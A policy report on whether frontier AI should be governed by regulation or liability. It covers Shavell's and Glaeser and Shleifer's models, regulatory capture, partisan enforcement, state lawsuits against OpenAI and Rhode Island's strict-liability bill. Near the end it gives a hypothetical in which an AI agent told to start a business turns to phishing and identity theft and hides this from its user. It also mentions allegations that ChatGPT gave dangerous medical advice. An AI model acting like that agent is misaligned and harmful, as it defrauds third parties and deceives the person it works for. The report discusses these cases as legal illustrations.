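# Government capacity and political trustworthiness in the choice between regulation and liability for AI

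## Regulation, liability and the quality of government

Regulation and liability are the two main legal means of controlling dangerous activities, and governments are now deciding how far to rely on each for artificial intelligence (AI). Under regulation, a public body sets rules or requires approvals in advance, and it can penalise a breach even if no one has been harmed. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and a court decides whether the duty exists and how much is due. Most risky businesses are subject to both. For example, fire codes require a restaurant to mark its exits, and customers hurt in a fire can still sue the owner.

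A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, might be about to release a model that its own testers think could help criminals break into hospital networks. A regulator with the right powers could refuse to approve the release, or fine the company for skipping a safety test. Without such a regulator, the release would go ahead, and the hospitals could sue if they were attacked.

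Much of the argument over regulation and liability concerns whether officials understand the technology and whether an AI company could pay for the damage its model causes. But officials can also favour or punish companies for political reasons. A government might block a model because its maker has quarrelled with the president, or approve it because the maker gave to the president's campaign. This raises the question of whether the choice between regulation and liability should depend on how competent a country's agencies are and how far people can trust them to keep politics out of their decisions.

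Current law mixes regulation and liability. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, regulators in the European Union can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content. From December 2026, a separate EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective AI software. In the United States, federal legislation has moved slowly, and people seeking redress mostly rely on older laws and the courts.

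### When the law steps in, and who sets it in motion

Choosing between regulation and liability means deciding both when the law intervenes and who sets it in motion, though people often treat this as one choice. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, separates the two. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) illustrates the timing with a restaurant. An authority can keep it shut until it passes inspection, penalise it for unmarked exits whether or not there is ever a fire, or do nothing until somebody gets burned. In private enforcement, injured people or their lawyers can sue without an official's agreement. In public enforcement, an official or agency acts, through its own orders or by going to court.

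Any timing can go with either enforcer. A private person can even act before harm, by asking a court for an injunction, an order to stop a dangerous activity. For the hospital example, the combinations look like this:

| | Private enforcer | Public enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | A hospital asks a court to forbid the release | An agency withholds approval, or fines the developer for skipping a test |
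| **After harm** | The hospital sues for its losses | A state attorney general sues for penalties |

The bottom right-hand box causes the most confusion. A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 1 June 2026, in what his office called the first state-led suit against the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix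 found large identical passages in the eight documents (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also counted five new complaints from private plaintiffs.

A judge will preside over all thirteen lawsuits, but in eight of them a public official chose the defendant. In those eight, the states also seek to shape future conduct, as regulation does. They want fines of up to $50,000 per violation and, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), restrictions on the testing of advanced models. Preferring courts to agencies is therefore not enough to keep politics out of AI oversight, since attorneys general have voters to please.

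### Shavell's four factors

The standard economic account of the choice, Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), is two decades older. It lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

As a rule of thumb, the state should rely on liability rather than regulate in advance if companies understand their own risks better than it does. An official may have no idea how likely someone is to step on a particular exposed wire, but the owner probably does, and the prospect of paying for injuries makes the owner think about it. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, a ban works better, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter people from a danger they are unaware of.

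*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring official approval of frontier models, argues that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of possible harms because those harms are so hard to predict. It disputes that developers are better placed than officials to judge the risks, even though developers have run the models and officials mostly have not. It cites Gabriel Weil for the contrary view that tort law (the law under which people sue over accidents and other civil wrongs) should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Unpredictability also makes regulation harder, because no agency can write a rule against a danger that nobody has thought of, but an agency can delay a release until somebody has examined the model.

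Courts also have a knowledge problem. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who see AI as good for society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. In that case, judges and juries will have to decide what counts as reasonable care in training and releasing a model while the industry's norms are still forming.

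A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Shavell's examples are cinemas that burn down and nuclear plants that leak. One remedy is compulsory insurance. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, an insurer that prices the risk properly makes the company pay now, through its premium, for the risk of a distant catastrophe. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

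Lawsuits are less likely when harm is hard to trace, slow to appear, or spread thinly over many people. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the workplace, medical X-rays or bad luck caused it. With AI, responsibility may lie with the model's maker, the cloud provider, the firm that customised the model or the user who gave it the task. That makes suits harder but not impossible. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself, without examining the software.

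The last factor, administrative cost, favours liability. Courts act only after harm occurs, and most risky behaviour never causes any. Shavell (2012) later showed in a formal model that this gives negligence law a built-in saving over regulation, which has to check on everyone. The saving is huge for car accidents and icy pavements, but it is probably much smaller for frontier AI, because there are few developers to check and the potential harm is large relative to the cost of inspection.

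Shavell concluded that societies had broadly got the division between liability and regulation right, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

### Why using both usually beats using one

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses the first three factors mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

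Liability gets this wrong in two places. Victims sue only with some probability *q*, and the company cannot pay out more than its assets, *y*. So the company minimises a different total:

*x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}*

where *min{h, y}* is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose the frontier developer has $2 billion in assets, its model could do $10 billion of harm, and there is a 50% chance that victims sue. The developer can lose at most $2 billion, so if the accident happens, its expected payment is 0.5 × $2 billion, or $1 billion, which is a tenth of the harm.

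Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of the accident. It would spare society $100 million in expected harm but the developer only $10 million in expected payments, so a developer that considers only its own costs would not buy it. A regulator could change that decision by fining developers that lack the safeguard, and the fine could be far smaller than the damages for the accident. A developer certain to be fined $30 million would buy the safeguard, and a company with $2 billion could easily pay that fine.

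Regulation has a different flaw. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average company. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little.

When regulation and liability are combined, the regulatory standard sets a minimum level of care for companies that the threat of lawsuits does not deter, while that threat leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, which burdens safe companies less. In Shavell's example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator working alone should require every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard drops to $70, and nearly all of them choose to spend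 more than that.

Regulation and liability do not always need to be combined. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability is enough by itself. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, however, the best standard in Shavell's example goes back up to $86.12, and the threat of lawsuits adds nothing to it. Companies in that case still expect to pay for at least 30% of any harm they do, whereas the AI developer above expects to pay for 10%. With an expected payment that low, the model supports relying on a strong regulator, with lawsuits in a minor role unless insurance or easier suits raise the expected payment.

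### Ignorant regulators and partisan ones

That conclusion assumes that officials are impartial. Shavell's regulator may be ignorant, but it never favours or targets anyone. He mentions interest-group pressure once in the 1983 paper, as a reason why actual laws might depart from his theory, and a footnote in the 2003 chapter allows that a police officer might frame somebody for a reward or extort money. Neither point enters the analysis. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer went further by allowing both courts and regulators to make errors, so that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each is. However, the errors they consider are mistakes about whether a precaution is worth its cost.

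More data will help an ignorant regulator write rules that fit each company better, but it will not cure favouritism. A partisan regulator with more data will find more faults in the company it dislikes and can still overlook the same faults in the company it likes. If penalties depend on friendships with the regulator, companies will notice, and a developer may gain more from a dollar spent on those friendships than from a dollar spent on safety.

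This report distinguishes capacity from political trustworthiness. *Capacity* is the staff, expertise, money, information and legal powers that a public body needs to do its job. *Political trustworthiness* is how far officials apply the law by its own criteria, regardless of a company's friendships, donations or quarrels. This is close to what Rothstein and Teorell (2008) call impartiality in *What Is Quality of Government?*, which requires officials carrying out a law to consider only those facts about a case that the law specified beforehand.

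An agency can have capacity without being trustworthy, and the reverse, as restaurant inspections illustrate. Suppose a town has one honest inspector for two thousand kitchens and no laboratory. She is trustworthy but lacks capacity, so most of the dirty kitchens stay open because she never reaches them. Suppose the next town has thirty trained inspectors and a good laboratory. They have the capacity to find every fault, but they are untrustworthy because they close only the kitchens whose owners backed the mayor's opponent.

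Rothstein and Teorell describe how distrust kept two women from investing in their cafés near an airport in St Lucia. The cafés had a fine view of the sea but hardly any customers. The women would not add a porch and tables because they were squatters who could lose the land at any time, and they expected never to be able to afford to bribe the health inspectors. An AI developer that doubts whether following the rules will protect it has a similar reason to hold back on safety spending.

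Scholars disagree about how separate the two qualities are. Rothstein has argued that impartiality implies sufficient capacity. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, replies that this may be true but needs evidence, since a state could well be highly impartial and still unable to deliver services. He also warns against grading whole countries, because agencies within one government differ so much. Judging individual agencies seems right for AI, since what matters is the quality of the office that would inspect the model or bring the case.

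A government can be trustworthy in this sense whether its laws are strict or lenient. Rothstein and Teorell apply impartiality to the way officials use their power, and leave the content of policy to democratic argument. A government that loosens the rules for a donor has broken the norm, but loosening them for every AI developer is a policy choice, which critics may think reckless. Trustworthiness also differs from independence, which protects officials, in law and in practice, from orders or dismissal by elected politicians. Independence may help to produce impartial decisions, but a protected official can still play favourites. Fukuyama would give wide discretion to an agency full of professionals and much less to one full of "incompetent, self-dealing political appointees".

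People who agree that the quality of government matters draw different conclusions from it. Some want public regulators to take the main role, because they think a rich company can influence a court more easily than a specialised agency. Others would rely on private lawsuits wherever agencies are weak or partisan, because an injured person can sue without an official's permission. A third group would keep the public regulator but protect it from political control, chiefly by limiting the president's power to dismiss its heads. A fourth would have private bodies set the standards and audit the developers under public supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this approach and would also protect participating developers from tort suits over their users' misuse of a model.

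## The case for regulators where large companies can bend the courts

Between 1887 and 1917, the United States moved much of the control of business from courts to regulatory agencies. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argue that this happened because large companies had learned to subvert the courts. Their term "subversion" covers any use of money, delay, pressure or influence to escape a penalty, from hiring better lawyers to bribing the judge.

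Shavell's four factors would have predicted the opposite change, toward liability, because companies were growing richer and could pay larger damages.

### From the courtroom to the commission

For most of the nineteenth century, regulatory agencies hardly existed, and Americans harmed by a business sued it. Courts coped while businesses were small. A large though incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1888, one modestly sized Boston railroad employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government. By 1900, industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year.

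A dead worker's family had little chance against such an employer. The family had to prove that the company was negligent, and lost if the worker or a colleague had also been careless. Glaeser and Shleifer cite figures from the economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor showing that families received about eight months' pay on average, and that around 40% received nothing.

Some companies also broke the law to win. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought for control of the Erie railroad, each had judges who would issue injunctions at his request. Gould won by paying bigger bribes to more of New York's legislators.

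Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, and passed laws on food, medicines and meat inspection in 1906. Woodrow Wilson, who made regulation part of his programme, complained of state supreme courts "before which plain men could not get justice".

The bribery is better evidence of subversion than the accident payments are, because judges who awarded families nothing may have been applying the law faithfully. Such judges would be impartial in Rothstein and Teorell's sense, and the remedy would be a fairer law, whoever enforces it. This distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to trust courts today, though Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact mechanism does not matter for their purposes, since either way the companies did not pay for the harm.

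The reform that helped these families is also an awkward example for the argument. Glaeser and Shleifer count workers' compensation laws among the responses to failing courts. But Kantor and Fishback's *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation* describes those laws as a form of shared strict liability, which made payment after an accident more generous and much more certain. So the states fixed this problem with a more dependable kind of liability. Employers also supported the change. Fishback and Kantor's *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* notes that court decisions had begun to limit employers' defences, which made lawsuits harder to predict. Companies in firm control of the courts would have had less reason to want a new system.

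### When a penalty is worth escaping

Glaeser and Shleifer's model explains why a company might escape a lawsuit but obey a regulator, even if judges and regulators are equally easy to bend. In the model, a company can take a precaution or skip it. The symbols are theirs, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Cost of the precaution, per unit of production | 1 |
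| *S* | Scale of the company, in units of production | varies |
| *P1* | Probability of an accident without the precaution | 0.10 |
| *P2* | Probability of an accident with the precaution | 0.05 |
| *D* | Harm from an accident, per unit of production | 50 |
| *p* | Probability that the regulator catches a company without the precaution | 0.5 |
| *X* | Cost to the company of subverting a penalty | 1,000 |

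The precaution is worthwhile for most companies because it costs 1 per unit and prevents expected harm of 2.5 (0.05 × 50). One company in five has an accident probability of 0.02 with or without the precaution, and the regulator cannot tell which companies these are.

*X* is the amount a company must spend to make an official give up enforcing the law, so it depends on the official as well as the company. A judge or regulator gets some benefit from enforcing the law, such as a better career or the satisfaction of doing the job honestly. The company can make enforcement painful by intimidating the official, complaining to superiors, dragging out the case or donating to the official's opponents. The official gives up once the pain outweighs the benefit, so *X* is high where officials are honest and hard to hurt. If the penalty is larger than *X*, the company will spend *X* to avoid the penalty.

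The penalty must also be large enough to make the precaution worth buying, and how large that is depends on how often a careless company pays:

- **Regulation.** A company that skips the precaution pays if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The fine must be at least *C/p* per unit, or 2.
- **Negligence.** A careless company pays only if there is an accident, so the penalty must be at least *C/P1*, or 10.
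- **Strict liability.** The company pays after any accident, even if it was careful. The precaution only lowers its chance of paying from *P1* to *P2*, so the penalty must be at least *C/(P1 − P2)*, or 20.

Regulation needs the smallest penalty because inspectors find missing precautions more often than accidents happen. The minimum penalties grow with the company's scale, while *X* stays at 1,000. The next table shows each minimum multiplied by that scale.

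| Scale (*S*) | Regulation | Negligence | Strict liability | What works if *X* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 400 | 800 | All three |
| 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 | Regulation and negligence |
| 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Only regulation |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Nothing |

Liability is the better choice where it works. In this example, accidents cost society 4.2 per unit with no law. Regulation cuts the total cost of accidents and precautions to 3.2, and liability cuts it to 3.0. Regulation costs 0.2 more because it makes one company in five spend money on a useless precaution. If *D* were below 25, that waste would make regulation worse than doing nothing.

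At a scale of 1,000, any penalty large enough to change the company's behaviour is also large enough to make subversion worthwhile. A law would then only lead the company to waste money on subversion, so Glaeser and Shleifer recommend having no law.

In the model, the best choice therefore depends on the quality of government. Countries with the most honest and robust officials should rely on liability, those in the middle should regulate, and those where anyone can buy their way out of either should leave even flawed markets alone. To illustrate the middle group, Glaeser and Shleifer compare the Czech and Polish stock markets in the 1990s. The Czech government left securities mostly to the courts, and fraud wrecked the market. Poland copied American securities rules and set up an independent commission to enforce them, and its market grew quickly. The two countries also differed in many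 other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The outcome in the model depends on the ratio of *X* to *S*, so company size matters as much as the country. A court that deals well with a negligent bakery may fail against a railroad. The model is therefore relevant to AI even in countries with good courts, because AI companies are so large.

### What follows for frontier developers

Glaeser and Shleifer did not discuss AI, so the applications here are worked from their model. The developer in the earlier example could spend $20 million on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. In this version, it is rich enough to pay for all the damage, but it could defeat any claim or fine by spending $500 million on lawyers, lobbying and delay. After an accident, it would spend the $500 million rather than pay $10 billion. A 1% chance of spending $500 million costs it $5 million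 on average, which is less than the $20 million safeguard, so it would skip the safeguard. If a regulator had an even chance of noticing that the safeguard was missing, and the fine was $50 million, the developer would buy the safeguard, because fighting the fine would cost ten times as much as paying it and the expected fine of $25 million is more than the safeguard's price.

This problem is separate from that of companies being judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would not solve it by itself, because an insurer can also hire lawyers and delay a case.

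The advantage disappears if the regulator lacks capacity. If it has so few skilled staff that *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the smallest workable fine rises from 2 to 20 per unit, the same as for strict liability and twice as much as for negligence. For a company with a scale of 200, the fine would have to be 4,000, and the company would escape it. At that scale, the regulator must catch more than one violator in five to have any effect.

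A frontier regulator's *p* would depend heavily on what the regulator required. It could easily check whether a developer had run a particular test and submitted the results, but it would struggle to check whether a developer had made its model secure against hackers, and it is unclear whether today's agencies have the skill. Glaeser and Shleifer favour clear rules because compliance with them is easier to check. There are also few frontier developers, so an agency could visit all of them. But *p* measures only how likely the regulator is to notice a missing precaution. If the required test does nothing to prevent accidents, every developer is in the position of the one company in five, and a high *p* only ensures that they all waste money on the test.

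Very rare accidents strengthen the case for regulation. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.001 without the precaution and 0.0005 with it, and lower still for the companies that gain nothing from it. The smallest workable penalty is now 1,000 per unit for negligence and 2,000 for strict liability, but still 2 for regulation. With *X* at 1,000, negligence law fails for any company with a scale above 1, while regulation works up to a scale of 500. The precaution is worth requiring only if the harm exceeds 2,500 per unit. Many people fear AI accidents of this kind, which are very unlikely in any given year but disastrous if they happen.

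By contrast, the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) recommends lawsuits for very unlikely events, because lawsuits may cost less to administer than rules. That saving is probably small for frontier AI, and the prospect of a lawsuit after an accident deters a company only if it expects to have to pay.

Many harms from AI are much more common than that. If a chatbot regularly gives dangerous medical advice, an accident is likely, and fairly modest damages could persuade its maker to fix it. Lawsuits should work better here, but Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a steel mill that concedes one injury claim invites all the similar ones. A chatbot's maker has the same reason to fight a small claim as hard as a huge one.

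Regulation's advantage also depends on when a company has to pay for its influence. The 2001 paper describes subversion as an investment made before any accident, but it compares the cost with the full penalty, which makes sense only if the company can wait until it faces a penalty. If the company with a scale of 200 faced a negligence penalty of just over 2,000 and had to buy influence in advance, it would choose between a precaution for 200, a one-in-ten chance of the penalty, and influence for 1,000. It would take the precaution, so negligence law would work. The case for regulation is therefore strongest when companies can use tactics that wait until after the harm, such as delaying a trial or offering a desperate victim a small settlement. It is weaker for political friendships, which take years to build, unless one friendship protects the company against many penalties.

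### Courts that fail without corruption

Courts can also fail to hold companies liable even when no one has improperly influenced them. In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) notes that the usual case against regulation assumes courts are cheap, predictable and impartial, and he doubts all three assumptions.

On cost, he cites a study he wrote with colleagues, which surveyed legal experts in 109 countries about evicting a tenant who has stopped paying and collecting on a bounced cheque. Even these simple cases were slow and cumbersome, and the person suing could not be sure of the result. On predictability, he cites research on 5,000 American bankruptcy filings, in which some judges consistently favoured creditors more than others did. In another study, California appeal judges interpreted standard arbitration clauses differently because of details such as the size of the print.

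Bias is hard to correct because trial judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what happened and appeal courts rarely reopen the facts. A judge who sympathises with employers, for example, can find the company's expert more convincing. Most judges also know little about the industries that come before them, so they have to learn from lawyers and experts working for one side or the other.

A trial over an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would have all these problems. The two sides' experts would disagree about what the developer's tests should have revealed, and a judge with no technical training would have to choose between them. Regulation makes the question simpler. Shleifer gives the example of a factory inspector who checks whether there are enough fire exits and whether the workers are wearing helmets. An AI regulator might check whether the developer ran a required test before release.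 A judge can use such a checklist too, so even someone who prefers lawsuits has a reason to want some regulation. Shleifer notes that many financial regulations already set the standard but leave enforcement to private lawsuits.

Regulators also do not have to wait for a victim to come forward. In *Law Enforcement Under Incomplete Law*, Pistor and Xu regard this as the main practical difference between regulators and courts. They argue that courts may fail to deter harm where the law is incomplete, as the law on AI is.

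Shleifer thinks courts suit unusual disputes that need little technical knowledge, and regulators suit disputes that are technical or very common. Frontier AI is technical, but it has few developers and so far few cases. Shleifer and Casey Mulligan found more regulation in US states and countries with larger populations. They concluded that regulation has a set-up cost, which is worth paying only when it can be spread over many disputes. By that reasoning, a regulator for a handful of AI companies would not be worth the cost unless preventing a single accident could save enough to cover it.

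### Companies can subvert regulators too

Shleifer admits that regulators, like judges, may be lazy, ignorant or biased. They also deal with the same companies for years, so an industry may capture them far more thoroughly than it could capture judges.

Thomas and Thomas (2022) reply in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, since people can subvert both. They think the details of an institution, especially how centralised it is and whether others can contest its decisions, matter more than whether it is a court or an agency. This supports Fukuyama's recommendation to judge individual agencies and courts rather than whole categories.

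In *Shleifer's Failure*, a scathing review of the book that collects Shleifer's papers on the subject, Klick (2013) asks why industrialists who dominated the judges could not dominate the regulators just as easily. One answer comes from the 2001 model, in which judges and regulators are equally easy to subvert, but a regulator's fines are so small that obeying is cheaper than fighting.

Klick's question is harder to answer if a company can try to change or block the rule itself. In the example, a company with a scale of 200 pays 200 for the precaution. If it has to pay that every year and could get the rule repealed by spending 1,000, it would recover the money in five years. Small fines give a company little reason to evade a rule, but they don't prevent it from capturing the people who write the rules. A frontier developer that wouldn't spend $500 million to fight a $50 million fine might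 spend that much to prevent a licensing law.

Scholars disagree about how often industries capture their regulators. The economist George Stigler claimed in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in ProMarket, calls that false as a general rule but true in some important cases. Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman takes a position in between. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that industries usually resist new regulation but, once it exists, heavily influence what the agency does.

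Peltzman's version fits the period Glaeser and Shleifer describe. Industry fought the new agencies, and worries about capture became prominent only after the Second World War. Glaeser and Shleifer think that by then American judges had become harder to corrupt, and litigation regained some ground. If so, regulators' advantage is temporary and has to be rechecked in each period. Braman, Gabaldan and Cho (2025), in *Reconstituting Corporate Power*, argue that corporate influence over American politics and law has lately increased while federal oversight has weakened, which would be bad for both courts and regulators.

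There is also little direct evidence that regulation takes over where courts fail. Klick and Eric Helland compared state insurance regulation with class actions over the same kinds of conduct and found no sign that one replaced the other. This finding is less damaging to the later version of the model in Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), which adds the option of combining regulation and litigation.

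### Officials with political aims of their own

In the 2001 model, companies sway officials, but politicians never use officials against a company. A regulator may give in to a company's pressure, but it never opens a case to please a president or to punish a donor to the other party.

Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that this argument leaves out a possibility raised by Fred McChesney, that politicians introduce regulation to attract campaign contributions and bribes. They accept that this counts in favour of doing nothing. One of their examples shows how it can happen. In 1992, Russia set up a commission to control monopolies, but it could not stand up to the large enterprises. Instead, it drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their power in local markets. The firms had to register, and many paid bribes to get off the lists.

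In a 2021 talk, Shleifer said that politicians in many countries impose burdensome rules and then collect money or favours for relief from them. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) weighs abuse by the state against the harm private parties do to one another.

Letting *X* vary between companies adds partisanship to the 2001 model. Suppose two AI developers each have a scale of 200. The first is friendly with the government, so the regulator gains little by enforcing the law against it, and the developer can escape a penalty for 100. That is less than the smallest workable fine of 400, so it can ignore the rules. The second developer has quarrelled with the government and would have to spend 5,000 to escape a penalty, so every penalty in the table would be effective against it. Averaging the two values of *X* would make the agency look reasonably robust,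 even though it had no control over the first company.

The model does not include penalties against companies that have done nothing wrong. A fine encourages care only because companies can avoid it by being careful. If a hostile regulator will fine the second developer regardless of its conduct, the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution.

Clear rules limit this kind of abuse, but they do not prevent it. Klick cites a study which found that traffic police were more likely to fine drivers from out of town, especially when local budgets were tight. Few rules are clearer than a speed limit, and the drivers may all have broken it, but the police still chose whom to fine. Shleifer considers it an advantage that regulators' superiors can direct them and reward them for finding violations. But superiors with a grudge against a company can use the same powers to have regulators look for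 violations there.

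## The case for private liability where government is weak or partisan

A regulator can protect a favoured company by never opening a case against it. Private lawsuits are harder for a government to block, because anyone the company has injured can sue without an official's permission. People who distrust their government therefore have a reason to want these lawsuits to be the main check on AI developers.

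Proponents of private liability give three reasons for relying on it where government is weak or partisan. Courts can hold a developer to account without officials first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Developers often know things about their own models that officials don't, and the prospect of paying for harm makes them act on that knowledge. And a politician who could control one agency head would struggle to control every plaintiff, judge and jury in the country.

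Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for the first two steps in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) and *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He starts from the economic point that developers profit from releasing a model while strangers bear much of the risk. Neither article deals with officials who favour or punish particular companies. The third step extends his case, drawing on other scholars' work.

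### Capture, and why many courts may resist it

The classic reason to doubt regulators is Stigler's theory of capture, which Dickinson (2026) applies to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson explains that each company in an industry has a lot at stake in a new rule, so it has good reason to lobby and to help draft the text, while each member of the public has so little at stake that hardly anyone fights back. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors, which costs 100 million customers $5 a year each and brings three established developers $500 million a year in total. Each developer gains about $167 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbyists, but few customers would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5.

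A captured regulator can still write strict rules. The rule in this example could be very strict and still benefit the companies that asked for it, as long as it hurts their smaller rivals more. Dickinson thinks AI regulation is especially prone to capture because officials have to ask the companies how the technology works. A large company can then present its own methods as "best practices", knowing that rivals with less money will struggle to copy them.

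Dickinson uses the elevator as a historical example. American courts first applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevator accidents, and legislatures then added detailed rules. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson remarks that this must have pleased the elevator operators' union, though he does not show that the union was responsible for the law.

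Apart from capture, a president can turn a regulator against a company. Dickinson treats such biased enforcement as a further reason to rely on general law, which applies to everyone, "politically favored or not". He worries, for example, about what an aggressive agency could do with a vague ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative website designs). The standard of "reasonable care" is just as vague, but no single agency decides what it means.

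Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency. The same should be true of a president. Suppose a government friendly to a developer has an even chance of getting any one official to drop a case. A single agency would drop it half the time. If ten injured people sued in ten states, and the judges were just as easy to sway but decided independently, the chance of the government getting all ten suits dropped would be about one in a thousand.

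Having many decision-makers protects better against favouritism than against persecution. If one judge in ten is biased against a developer that the government dislikes, ten suits give the developer a 65% chance of facing at least one such judge. A plaintiff must still show a real injury, however, and the developer can appeal. Courts are also not fully independent of one another, because a single statute can limit every suit at once. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that industries have long lobbied for such laws under the name of "tort reform".

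### Acting without agreement on the risk

Some experts think advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe, and others think the danger is exaggerated. Weil argues that this disagreement paralyses regulation, because somebody has to decide how strict the rules should be before anyone knows who is right. Liability does not require that decision, because developers will pay little if the optimists are right and a lot if the pessimists are.

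Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rule in advance, and says his proposal is not a defence of judge-made law. Courts might take years to settle the rules, and developers will change their behaviour now only if they expect to pay damages later. His version of liability therefore needs at least one political decision. Under a partisan government, that decision is still less risky than a regulator's daily choices about whom to inspect and fine, because legislators who write a general rule do not know who will later sue under it.

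Weil's second step builds on Shavell's point that companies often know their own risks best. Regulation gives a company a reason to do what the rules require but little reason to do more, whereas under liability a developer that discovers a better safeguard saves money by using it, even if regulators don't know about it. Weil thinks this matters a great deal for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so no regulator could specify the right precautions.

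### Negligence and strict liability

The incentive to develop new safeguards depends on which liability standard a court applies. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and Weil expects courts to interpret this narrowly. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. With AI, he expects courts to ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all, so a developer could meet the standard without developing any new safeguards.

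Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so any safeguard that prevents accidents saves it money. Weil compares this with the law on dynamite and pet tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If a neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to compensate you even if the cage was good.

American courts apply this rule to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous". According to van der Merwe and colleagues, frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list and usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. Makers of defective products also face a partly strict form of liability, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, for now, ordinary negligence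 is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they don't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. That also gives a judge who sympathises with the company fewer ways to excuse it. But in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, where companies pay to escape penalties, strict liability gives a company the most reason to subvert the court, because it needs the largest penalties to change the company's behaviour.

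### Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358

Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which would have created a form of strict liability for cases in which an AI system does something wrongful and no person is legally responsible.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, Weil writes, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may be unable to.

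The bill's House counterpart, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), shows how the victims could win instead:

1. **The model is large enough.** Its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also covers some expensive modifications of such models.
2. **The victim was not using the model.** The people whose identities the agent stole qualify.
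3. **The model caused the injury by conduct that would be wrongful in a person.** The test is whether a sane adult who did the same thing would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. Identity theft passes easily.
4. **No one else is to blame.** Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.
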